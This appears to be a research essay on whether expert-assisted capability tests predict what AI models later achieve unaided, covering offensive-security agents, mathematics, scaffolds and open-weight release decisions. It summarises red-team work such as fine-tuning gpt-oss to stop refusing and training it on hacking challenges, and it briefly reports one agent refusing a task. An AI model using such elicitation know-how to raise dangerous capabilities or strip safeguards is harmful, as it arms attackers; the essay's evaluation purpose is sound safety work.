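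Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code with the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people running it used simple prompts with no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

This doesn't show that a test assisted by experts would have given too low an estimate. The participants in the first trial were novices and people with some technical background, so their results can't stand in for H. The models and the software around them also changed between the two reports. Only a rerun of GPT-5 or Opus 4.1 in a good agent scaffold could show whether the people or the chat interface had held those models back.

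Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model take advantage of progress that a different model had made on the target system. This is a concern for defenders because they may leave a system half repaired after an attack. It also makes the newer models' performance harder to interpret, since at least one of their successes may have benefited from earlier progress.

### How an expert can make a capable model worse

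An expert who writes clear prompts and knows the subject well can still make a model perform worse. He may correct an unusual approach before it has had time to work, or push the model towards a method he knows when another would work better. Suppose a model completes 60% of its tasks unaided. An expert fixes half of the failures, adding 20 percentage points, but causes a third of the successes to fail, removing 20. H and U are then both 60%, so the expert appears to have had no effect. A scaffold that supplied only the useful corrections would reach 80%.

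To check whether expert help is lowering the estimate, the evaluator can copy the run whenever the expert wants to step in, then continue one copy with the correction and the other without it. If the uncorrected copy often succeeds where the corrected one fails, the expert is doing harm. Running both copies costs more in model fees but takes little extra expert time, and it can distinguish a stuck run from a slow one. The evaluator can also count a task as within the model's reach if either the assisted or the unaided runs solve it, as long as both sets of runs have a fixed number of attempts.

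Experts may also build a method they know into the scaffold. In the university competition, the two agents designed for capture-the-flag tasks did worse with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 than the two more general ones. The specialised agents gave the model custom commands or a fixed set of tools, while the general ones let it use ordinary commands and install whatever it needed. Tang and colleagues think models are less familiar with the custom commands. The agents also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate this cause.

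Research on teams of people and AI systems suggests when harm is most likely. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared each team with the person alone or the AI alone, whichever had done better, and expressed the difference in standard deviations:

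| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |

In one experiment, an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, but together they reached 69%. In the same researchers' experiment on classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, people scored 81% and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

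For an assisted run, this suggests that an expert is most likely to lower the score on tasks the model already does better than the expert. The evaluator can identify these tasks by comparing the unaided runs with the control in which experts work alone. The effect probably won't be the same size in an assisted run. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, and in over 95% of the systems the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, whereas in an assisted run the model does most of the work and the person advises. On tasks that involved creating something, which are closer to writing a program, the teams did slightly better than either partner alone, although that gain wasn't statistically significant. The analysis also left out tasks that neither partner could attempt alone, and some of the most important tasks in an assisted test may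 be like that.

### Scaffolds that nobody in the test tried

An expert usually works with the model in one scaffold, while F(T) depends on the best scaffold available by date T. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source agents, all using GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. The five had only 52 solved problems in common. The best agent solved 147, but 184 were solved by at least one agent, so the best one missed 37 problems that the same model could solve in another scaffold.

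Testing the model with only the best agent would have given a success rate of 49%, while running all five agents and always recognising a correct solution would have given 61%. Part of the difference is probably luck, because five agents get five attempts at each problem, and the comparison has no control in which the best agent tried every problem five times. The 184 solutions are also useful only if something like the benchmark's hidden tests can identify them. On the other hand, five agents are a small sample of the scaffolds programmers could build around a model.

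AI models can design scaffolds too. Hao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read records of GPT-5 mini's runs and rewrite that model's prompts, tools and memory without changing its weights. Over 13 sets of tasks, GPT-5 mini averaged 66.2 with the new scaffolds, compared with 60.1 with the best of three methods designed by people. The gain was 12.5 points on one set of data-analysis tasks but less than 2 points on each of the two software projects. When GPT-5 mini rewrote its own scaffolds, they did not beat the human designs in most areas.

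This result is relevant to open-weight models because the stronger model was needed only to design the scaffold. Somebody could use a newer model to build a scaffold around an old one, then run the old one without further advice. But like the instruction-writing program in the previous section, the stronger model needed practice tasks with reliable scores, about 20 per area.

### When more human effort gave better results

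An AI Security Institute exercise, described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, provides some evidence on the other side. Staff spent two weeks using models to look for security faults in a test copy of the institute's research platform. They tried three methods, each of which took more human time to set up than the last. In the first, a coding agent reviewed the source code. In the second, an autonomous agent probed the running system. In the third, a security researcher directed a model interactively, approving every action and following up the best leads himself.

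The institute found that the two methods that took more human effort up front gave more conclusive and useful results. The code review produced the most warnings of serious faults, but many of these faults were minor or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort through the warnings, so the code review took the most human time in the end, even though it was the quickest to set up.

This is evidence for the value of human work, but only partly for the value of steering. Both the autonomous agent and the researcher working with a model found the most important fault, an attack that required five steps. The institute's engineers could follow the attack but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens. For the autonomous agent, the human effort went into building the test and defining its goal. The agent also had a clear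 sign of success, since it either reached data it shouldn't have been able to read or didn't. The code review had no equivalent sign and relied on people to recognise real faults.

The exercise covered one platform, and the institute doesn't give a count of confirmed faults for each method, so we can't tell from it how often expert steering would find something that an autonomous agent misses. The exercise suggests that an evaluator with limited expert time should consider spending some of it on a good automatic check, which can then score hundreds of unaided runs.

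### What happened to human help in chess

People have worked with machines for longer in chess. In June 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a six-game match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a chess program (History of Information, *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*). Between 2005 and 2008, teams of people and programs, known as centaurs, competed in a series of freestyle tournaments (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024, *Modeling the Centaur*).

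The person in such a team usually decided which program to follow when the programs disagreed, and contributed little chess judgement of his own, according to the Marginal Revolution post *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). Later the programs became so strong that his choices no longer helped. Choosing between programs became useful again once there were strong ones with very different designs, but by then another program made the choice.

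This resembles an assisted run in which an expert picks among a model's proposed actions. It shows that software can take over the choosing, and that a person who was once useful can stop being so. It is weak evidence for the stand-in claim because the chess programs themselves improved enormously, whereas F(T) keeps the weights fixed. Chess also has exact rules and a definite result, so programmers can use thousands of games to test whether a program chooses better than a person. For many tasks in an assisted test, a comparison on that scale would be slow and expensive, and some tasks have no definite result to compare.

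## Comparing assisted results with what automation later achieved

To find out whether expert help predicts automation, somebody has to keep the old model and try it again with new software. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model unaided and with experts, and record which tasks it solves each time.
2. Save the weights, the scaffold, the test environment and the scoring rules, and fix the date and budget of the later run.
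3. Keep the tasks and the experts' logs private.
4. On the chosen date, run the same weights in the best software available, with nobody helping.
5. Compare the two lists of solved tasks, and count the false alarms and the misses.

Keeping the test tasks private matters even though the old model's weights are fixed, because a later scaffold may search the web or query a newer model, and either could supply a solution published since the original test.

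METR recommends the later comparison to check the evaluators' declaration that their safety margin covers future improvements. Evaluators also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's score dramatically. Another team can test this without waiting for new software. If that team raises the score a lot within a few weeks, the original unaided score was too low.

### A worked example

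Suppose a model tries to build and publish 40 small programs and succeeds with 8. Experts then help with all 40. The model publishes the same 8 again and 14 of the 32 it had failed, so H is 55%. A year later, the evaluator runs the same weights in a new scaffold with nobody helping. It publishes the original 8 and 12 of the other 32, so F(T) is 50%.

The forecast looks good, but only 8 of those 12 programs are among the 14 that the experts rescued:

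| | New software solves it | New software fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts rescued it | 8 | 6 (false alarms) | 14 |
| Experts could not | 4 (misses) | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 12 | 20 | 32 |

The assisted test was wrong about ten of the 32 programs, but the totals don't show this because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel out.

The test still gave some evidence, though fairly weak, of which programs automation would later solve. The new software solved 8 of the 14 programs that experts had rescued (57%) and 4 of the 18 they hadn't (22%). If its 12 successes had been spread at random over the 32 programs, about five would have been among the 14 rescued ones on average, and eight or more would have been among them about 5% of the time.

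Even a real link between assisted success and later automation might only reflect difficulty, since some tasks are easier for experts and software alike. The evaluator can check this by making a second forecast without the assisted runs, such as predicting that automation will succeed on the 14 programs that people finish fastest. If those 14 also include eight of the 12 later successes, the experts' help did not improve the forecast.

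Some results will also change by chance. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro attempted 48 very hard mathematics problems twice without expert help, once through its web app and once in Epoch AI's own scaffold. It solved six problems in each run but eight in all, so each run included two that it did not solve in the other. The first run would have predicted the second run's total correctly, but with two false alarms and two misses. To estimate the effect of chance, the evaluator should also rerun the old scaffold on the later date. If it now solves three of the 32 programs, luck may account for about three of the new scaffold's 12.

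*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that new software can also change which tasks a model solves without increasing how many it solves. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) suggests a reason. On a benchmark in which agents rerun the code behind published research, Claude Opus 4.6 took 41% of its answers from the text output of unmodified code in one scaffold and 21% in another, where it read answers off charts much more often. An expert may therefore help the model solve tasks that suit one way of working, while the next scaffold leads it to work differently.

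### Reruns that began without an assisted score

No published study appears to have compared a model's human-assisted score with what automation later achieved. The closest studies compare the same model in weaker and stronger scaffolds, starting from an unaided score. They show how far later automation can raise the score above that starting point, but not whether a human-assisted score would have predicted the increase.

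Gains from better scaffolds and elicitation vary a lot. Better scaffolds added 8 percentage points in METR's experiment with GPT-4. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a much larger gain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a set of real software problems, from 33% with little elicitation to 62.2% with a lot, though Anthropic released two versions of that model, so the weights may have differed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) mentions a test on unproved mathematical conjectures in which neither a library of research papers nor a scaffold with helper agents and memory improved on a very simple agent. Assisted tests would be useful if they could predict these differences, but nobody has checked whether they can.

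*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes something close to the second half of the test. Evaluators would hold the model fixed and improve the scaffold in stages. The model would start with no tools, then be able to run tests, then search code, then write tools and keep them for later rounds. The paper also notes that AI companies mostly repeat their safety tests after a training event, such as the end of a training run. Published weights may never go through another such event, so such a schedule might never prompt a retest, however much the software around them improves.

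### Cybench with and without guidance

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to an assisted test because it has scores with and without guidance for the same models and tasks. It contains 40 tasks from professional-level capture-the-flag competitions, each divided into a series of questions, the last of which asks for the flag. In guided runs, the agent received the questions one at a time, so it knew what to look for next. The researchers wrote the questions in advance with access to the solutions, and couldn't adapt them to the model's mistakes as a live expert would.

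Each model had one attempt per task in each condition:

| Model | Solved without guidance | Solved with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Guidance helped four of the eight models and hurt three. Together, the models solved 31 tasks in 320 attempts without guidance and 35 in 320 with it. A single task changes a model's score by 2.5 percentage points, so luck could explain most of the differences. The guided runs also allowed five steps per question, while the unguided runs allowed 15 for the whole task, so the agent often had more steps as well as more information.

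Guidance had a larger effect in one of the other scaffolds, which gave the model a fuller command line and counted the best of three attempts. There, guidance raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 20.0% to 27.5%. The guided model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team just over two hours, while no unguided model solved a task that had taken people more than 11 minutes.

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that unguided scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, far above any guided score from 2024. This doesn't make the guided scores a failed forecast, because the later scores came from models with different weights. Some of the later scores also cover only part of the benchmark, and the tasks have been public for years, so newer models may have seen solutions in training.

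Newer models probably explain most of the rise. With Cybench's own agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) made the opposite comparison in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They kept the model, GPT-5, and replaced Cybench's agent with ARTEMIS, their own much more elaborate scaffold. The score rose from 45.9% to 48.6%, which fits 17 and 18 tasks out of 37.

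An evaluator could still use Cybench for a retrospective test. The two Llama models and Mixtral have published weights, and Zhang and colleagues released their code and data. The evaluator could run these models in a current scaffold, without guidance or web access, and check whether they now solve the tasks they solved only with guidance in 2024. For Llama 3.1 405B, guidance raised the number of solved tasks from three to six. A difference of a few tasks is too small to settle the question, so the evaluator would first need to repeat the guided runs several times.

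### Do security agents need a human operator?

CAI is an open-source scaffold for security work that lets its user interrupt the agent at any point and redirect it. *CAI* (2025) predicted that by 2028 most actions in cybersecurity would be autonomous, "with humans teleoperating". A few months later, *CAI Fluency* (2025), from the same developers, called fully autonomous systems premature and stated that effective security operations still needed a person's expertise, judgement and oversight. If that remains true, assisted tests of security work will produce many false alarms.

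Lin and colleagues provide evidence on the other side. They had ten security professionals and several agents look for faults in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The score rewarded faults that were serious and hard to find or exploit. Five of the scaffolds used GPT-5 alone. With one of them the model refused the task, and another stalled early, so neither found anything. The table shows the other three:

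| Scaffold | Reports submitted | Valid reports | Score | Professionals it beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | 2 of 10 |
| Cybench's agent | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | 0 of 10 |

A second version of ARTEMIS, which combined models from several companies, scored 95.2 and came second overall.

With the same model, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as much as Cybench's agent. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and Cybench's agent after less than two hours, while ARTEMIS worked for all ten hours that counted. It keeps a task list and notes, summarises its progress before starting a new session, hands separate leads to copies of the model, and checks reports before submitting them. A human operator could do the same by reminding the model, dividing up the work and checking the results. Lin and colleagues say that ARTEMIS doesn't add to a model's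 security knowledge, which fits its tiny effect on Cybench's short puzzles. The scaffold seems to be a better substitute for a person who manages the work than for one who supplies security expertise.

Jones (2025), in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, quotes CAI's developers and argues that ARTEMIS points to a drastically different reality. Jones helped to run the study and was writing for Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security products. The study shows that an agent can work for hours without an operator and find serious faults. But Lin and colleagues excluded CAI and similar systems because they considered them only semi-autonomous, so the study doesn't show whether an operator would have helped. Nearly half of the reports from the GPT-5 version were wrong. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that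 they would normally have blocked. Each agent ran only once on the network, so the agents' rankings are uncertain.

The same study includes a very small assisted test. Lin and colleagues gave the agent hints, at five levels of detail, about four faults that people had found and the GPT-5 version had missed. The agent had one attempt of up to two hours at each level, and found every fault at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that it had trouble recognising the kind of fault, rather than doing the technical work that followed. Rerunning GPT-5 on these four tasks in a later scaffold, without hints, would be a start on the retrospective test. But the university has since repaired the faults, so an evaluator would have to rebuild them on a test network, which is a good reason to save the environment as well as the weights.

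### Mathematics with and without a mathematician

AI systems have recently solved many research problems in mathematics, some with a mathematician's help and some without. These cases would be good evidence if AI systems had solved the same problems first with help and later without it, but the records rarely allow that comparison.

The largest record is a public wiki that listed AI's contributions to the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and how much people had helped with each. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, counted the wiki's entries as of 30 June 2026. Human involvement was listed as significant for 116 problems. Another category contained 57 problems with non-significant human involvement and no comparable earlier work listed. The survey warns that a problem can appear in several categories, that some entries are partial or wrong solutions, and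 that nobody recorded all the failed attempts. We therefore can't use the counts to work out how often a problem that once needed human help later needed none.

Whether a result counts as autonomous or assisted can depend on a single human remark. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the first Erdős problem that mathematicians recognised as solved autonomously by AI, in January 2026. For a while, people believed that one of the AI's outputs had relied on a person's mathematical observation, which would have meant the result wasn't autonomous. Kevin Barreto, who had announced the proof, explained that nobody had supplied such an observation, and the mathematician Terence Tao vouched for the result. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that experts generally regard these early successes as solutions to relatively easy problems. One of the problems had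 appeared in a Chinese team-selection test in 2012.

Researchers also disagree about what autonomy means. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) proposes a scale whose highest level still includes regular human review and course correction, so a result at that level could easily come from an assisted run.

Adamczewski and Bloom list unclear human guidance among the flaws in the existing evidence. To avoid it, they tested five AI systems without human guidance on 68 Erdős conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Bloom had picked the problems for their difficulty and interest, and the systems had to write proofs that a computer could check, which can be harder than finding the argument. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that people had done the important work in earlier successes.

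*First Proof* (2026) asked what AI could do with unpublished research problems "without an expert in the loop". In its first round, in February, anyone could take part and the organisers didn't verify how much people had helped. In *First Proof Second Batch*, which covers the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves on ten new problems. For seven of them, at least one system produced a passing solution.

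In that round, an academic scaffold called ProofCouncil passed six problems, while a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro passed four of the nine problems that *ProofCouncil* (2026) compared. In the third round, in October, ProofCouncil passed nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra passed seven, again with no human help. Humanize, an open-weight system, passed none. Both the problems and the models changed between rounds, so the higher scores can't show that software had replaced an expert. RAND's follow-up to its trial with novices has a similar limitation, because it introduced newer models and newer software together.

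A later rerun should also be marked to the same standard as the original. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a further run on the third set of problems, in which a second language model compared the results with the published answers but didn't review the proofs. In the official round, two or three expert referees had read each submission. A system could pass the language model's check with an argument that a referee would reject.

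#### A problem solved first by people working with a model

The case closest to human help followed by automation is a problem about hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points. The task is to construct the largest possible hypergraph without a certain property, and a program can check any answer. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* credits Barreto and Liam Price with first eliciting a solution, from GPT-5.4 Pro. *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Epoch AI then replicated this in its own scaffold, where GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could all solve the problem at least some of the time.

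This looks like a correct forecast for one task, but Epoch AI doesn't say whether GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 share the same weights, and the other two models certainly don't. It's also unclear whether the replication reused any of the two men's prompts. If it did, the later runs still included their help. These runs also came so soon afterwards that they may show only that the model could already solve the problem alone, in which case U had been too low and the people had contributed little.

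Epoch AI has published the full conversation, so an outside evaluator could partly determine whether Barreto and Price's help mattered. The evaluator would classify each of their messages by the kind of help it gave, then run GPT-5.4 Pro many times with only the problem statement. If the model succeeded about as often without their messages, the case would provide no evidence about expert help.

Epoch AI may soon produce more cases of this kind. It announced plans in *About FrontierMath* (2026) to copy techniques from recent AI discoveries in mathematics into its testing. Its scaffold gives a model four runs at each problem, with up to a million output tokens per run. For a retrospective test, Epoch AI would also need to keep using the models that made the original discoveries.

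### How much people still step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) provides the best recent figure on human intervention, based on tasks that its own researchers gave to coding agents. Of the successful tasks from the previous six months that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one intervention. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but OpenAI says agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks.

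The figure doesn't show how many of those tasks the agents would have failed alone. An intervention could mean that a researcher supplied the decisive idea, answered a small question or interrupted out of impatience. An AI classifier also decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. Researchers gave agents different and harder work over time, so a steady rate of intervention could hide considerable progress on any fixed set of tasks.

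OpenAI is in a good position to run the retrospective test on its own work. If it has kept its old models and the records of these sessions, it could take tasks from early 2026 that succeeded after an intervention, restore the original files and run the same model in a newer scaffold without human supervision. It would also need a sample of tasks that failed despite an intervention, so that it could find misses as well as false alarms.

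Reports on the strongest security models describe a similar need for people. In May 2026, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reported on companies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 models. The models worked best when experienced researchers guided the work and separated real faults from false ones. Palo Alto Networks used these models to find 75 faults, compared with its usual five to ten a month, but about 30% of the models' reports were false. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used program curl, said Mythos had found one minor fault in it and reported several false ones.

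These accounts come from users, many of whom sell security services, and Axios describes no controlled comparison of the same model with and without an expert. The models have also changed since May. The most useful detail for the stand-in claim is that Cisco's researchers moved part of the expert's checking into the scaffold. Cisco warned in its guidance for using such models that unreviewed output was worthless because so many confident claims were wrong. Its researchers got better results when they told the system to state each claim in a form it could check, and then to check it. Palo Alto Networks' false reports also became less common after the company trained the model on the systems it was searching, but that gain belongs in the separate estimate for fine-tuning.

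## Using assisted results to decide on releasing model weights

Nobody has shown that a model's test results with expert help predict what it can do once that help is automated, so a developer who wants to publish the model's weights has to rely on a forecast that may be wrong. An error matters less when the model runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can restrict it or switch it off if a new scaffold makes it dangerous.

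The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on the practices of leading AI companies, warns that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with later ones. It suggests allowing for future improvements in techniques or treating results as valid only for a limited time. But weights released on the basis of such a result stay available after it expires.

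### What a red team can represent

A red team's results put an upper limit on the danger only if the team is at least as capable as the people it stands in for. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to attempt the same thing.

That condition is harder to meet when the software around the model keeps improving. A lone attacker can use every scaffold and fine-tuning method that other people publish, and a developer probably can't assemble a team that matches "the entirety of the ML research community". Redwood Research partly answers this by arguing that the red team can read the same publications, so it should stay ahead of any attacker who depends on them.

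That answer works only if the red team keeps testing. If a team tests a model in 2026, someone who downloads the weights may still be using them in 2028 with newer methods that the team didn't have. By testing after release, the team can find out that the model has become dangerous, but by then it can only warn people.

Redwood Research offers two remedies. The developer can forecast how much the model will improve, or monitor it by repeating the tests as methods advance. Publishing the weights weakens monitoring. Anyone can still rerun the tests, but the developer can no longer see how people use the model or restrict it if the results become more worrying. The decision to publish therefore depends mainly on the forecast.

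A developer can keep both remedies for a while by hosting the model first and publishing the weights later. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, gives this as an example of a safety measure. During the hosted period, outside programmers build scaffolds for the model, and the developer can measure how much those scaffolds improve on its unaided score. Six months of hosting would replace the first six months of the forecast with measurements. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that reversible deployment mainly helps with risks that grow gradually, and does much less against sudden, severe harm.

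### Four scores instead of one

An assisted score alone doesn't tell the people making the decision how much of the result depends on the expert. The evaluator should report four scores, measured on the same tasks with the same number of attempts:

| Score | Help allowed | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | What the model does alone in today's scaffold |
| Repaired | Fixes for spurious failures | What it can do alone once someone has removed the easy faults |
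| Automatable help | Also any help that somebody could derive from the task, public material and the model's output | What the same weights might do alone with later software |
| Full help | Anything the expert knows | What a skilled user can do with the model today |

The original stand-in claim compares later automation with the full-help score, H. The automatable-help score is probably a better forecast because it leaves out knowledge that software is unlikely to have. But it depends on someone's judgement about what software could do, and nobody has tested either version of the claim.

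The evaluator needs separate runs for each score. He can't calculate the automatable-help score from the full-help runs by discarding every success that involved an unautomatable hint, since the model might have succeeded without that hint.

A developer who wants to release the weights has a reason to classify help as unautomatable, because this lowers the forecast. Two people should therefore classify each kind of help independently, before they know the scores or which tasks succeeded only because of the help. If they disagree about an intervention, the evaluator can report the score under each classification.

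### When the danger threshold lies between two scores

Suppose a developer tests a model on 40 security tasks and has decided in advance that it won't publish the weights if software could soon solve 20 of them with nobody helping. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Score | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 8 | 20% |
| Repaired | 12 | 30% |
| Automatable help | 17 | 42.5% |
| *Danger threshold* | *20* | *50%* |
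| Full help | 26 | 65% |

The model solved nine more tasks with full help than with automatable help. On four of them, the expert supplied a published method or fact that the model hadn't found with a search tool but that a stronger model would probably know. On the other five, he did the hardest step himself or used unpublished experience. If the forecast includes advice from a stronger model, it rises from 17 tasks to 21 and crosses the threshold.

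#### The case for release

The best estimate of what the model will do alone is below the threshold. The full-help score is above it, but the threshold applies to software that works without an expert. The four tasks that need an adviser are also weak evidence against release, because anyone who can use the stronger model freely has little need for this model.

The developer may also argue that similar models are already public. OpenAI considered this when it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of its biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the larger gpt-oss model. One more model of about the same ability adds little danger.

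But if every developer reasons this way, each can release a model slightly more capable than the last until one crosses the threshold. OpenAI's researchers warned of this themselves in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) and recommended considering a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

#### The case for delay

The forecast is too imprecise to show that the model is below the threshold. Seventeen successes in 40 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 29% to 58%. Under METR's example protocol, the evaluator would repeat the tasks until the whole 95% confidence interval is below the threshold, correcting for early stopping, or else treat the model as above it. If the success rate stayed at 42.5%, getting the interval below the threshold would take about 170 independent attempts. Repeating the same 40 tasks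 reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't show how the model would do on different tasks.

The forecast could also be wrong because of misses, which are tasks that the experts couldn't solve but later automation does. Three misses would be enough to reach the threshold if the forecast was right about everything else.

How much error a developer can accept depends on the possible harm. METR gives the example of a 1% limit on the risk of catastrophe over an AI company's lifetime, which might mean less than 0.1% for each of its next few increases in scale. If we apply the 0.1% limit to this release and assume a 30% chance that software will cross the threshold, the chance that crossing it leads to catastrophe must be below about 1 in 300. If the developer hosts the model instead, it can probably restrict access after a retest shows the danger, so the same 30% carries much less risk.

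Delaying a release also holds up researchers and companies that need the weights. Since better software is always coming, a developer could use this argument to delay forever. A delay should therefore have an end date and a test that will determine whether to release the weights.

#### The case for further testing

The decision depends heavily on four tasks, which the evaluator can test directly. He can give the model a stronger adviser that hasn't seen the expert's hints and run each task many times without human help. If the model still fails, the estimate of 17 looks more reasonable. Each task it solves adds one to the forecast for later software that includes an adviser, so solving three would raise that forecast to the threshold of 20.

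METR thinks that when a model reaches a level of concern, the right response will often be to pause and develop better tests. It also warns that a company under pressure to release may design the new tests to get the result it wants. The developer should therefore publish its criteria before the new tests begin. In this case, it could commit to releasing the weights only if the model solves none of the four tasks in the adviser runs and fewer than 20 of the 40 in a rerun six months later, using the best software available by then.

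Given these numbers, the developer should probably host the model and run both tests. Waiting unnecessarily would delay the release by six months, but the developer can't take the weights back once it has published them.

### Other ways to estimate later gains

Expert help is only one way to estimate what a model might do after release.

#### Fine-tuning by the evaluator

The most direct alternative is for the evaluator to modify the model as an attacker would. Before the release of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger of its two models as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, their own training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the resources to build such a model from scratch.

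They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero and could be done with little loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. The biology version scored much better than the original on many tests, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats.

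The security training made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, possibly by chance. Every model scored 0% on five simulated networks unless it received hints. The researchers also tried several other ways to raise the security scores, such as having the model choose the best of several proposed actions at each step, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that solving 75% of the professional-level challenges would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching published code for faults could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

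OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" level in either field. Testing a fine-tuned model gives better evidence about fine-tuning than any assisted test could, because an expert helping a model can't permanently remove its refusals or change what it has learned.

The study is less informative about future scaffolds. Most failures in the security tests came from poor general habits. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. METR would count some of these as spurious failures, and an attentive person without security expertise could have corrected them. Wallace and colleagues list their simple scaffolds among the study's limitations, and cite earlier research in which agents did better when the scaffold tracked their progress and handed tasks to helpers.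 With such a scaffold, or a person doing the same job, the model might have scored above 0% on the simulated networks. The hints are the study's closest equivalent to expert help, but the researchers didn't use the results to forecast what later software might do.

#### A safety margin from past gains

The evaluator can also add a margin for future improvements, based on how much the scores of earlier models rose after training. One estimate comes from METR's GPT-4 experiment, in which scaffolds added 8 percentage points. In the invented case, adding 8 points to the repaired score of 30% gives 38%, which is below the threshold.

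The evaluator should add the 8-point margin to the repaired score. Adding it to the automatable-help score instead would give 50.5%, just above the threshold, but would count some of the improvement twice, because the experts have already supplied part of what the new scaffolds would add. The evaluator can then compare the repaired score plus the margin with the automatable-help score, as a second estimate of the same thing.

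The 8 points are only a rough guide. They represent about a year of one team's work on scaffolds, while thousands of people may work on an open-weight model. METR also notes that the gain may be too small because its selection of techniques was idiosyncratic and left out many obvious ones, or too large because it chose tasks of a difficulty likely to show differences between its agents.

In 2023, Epoch AI recommended studying how much models gain from combining several enhancements, since a single one often helps only with a narrow range of tasks. It also suggested tracking how fast the best enhancements improve, so that developers could use that rate to set their margins. It measured each gain as the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Eli and Joel tried to project these gains forward in *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*,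 but said their work was incomplete and involved a lot of guesswork.

A margin can include improvements that no expert in the test would have thought of, such as a new way to organise an agent's work. But it's an average from other models and tasks, and can't show which of the 40 tasks the model will learn to do.

#### Trends from elicitation experiments

Elicitation experiments, which the AI Security Institute suggests using as forecasts, could help the evaluator estimate when a model's unaided score will reach the threshold. Suppose a team works on the scaffold for three months and records the unaided score after one week, one month and three months. If the score is still rising steadily at the end, the evaluator can extend the curve to estimate the date. An automatable-help score of 42.5% doesn't show whether software will match it in six months or five years.

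The curve shows one team's progress with the ideas available at the time, so it could level off just before someone else publishes a much better method. METR has proposed measuring how its capability score rises with effort, but neither METR nor the institute has shown that such a curve predicts what outsiders later achieve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions new research on how different scaffolds affect its measurements, which is the kind of data needed for these forecasts.

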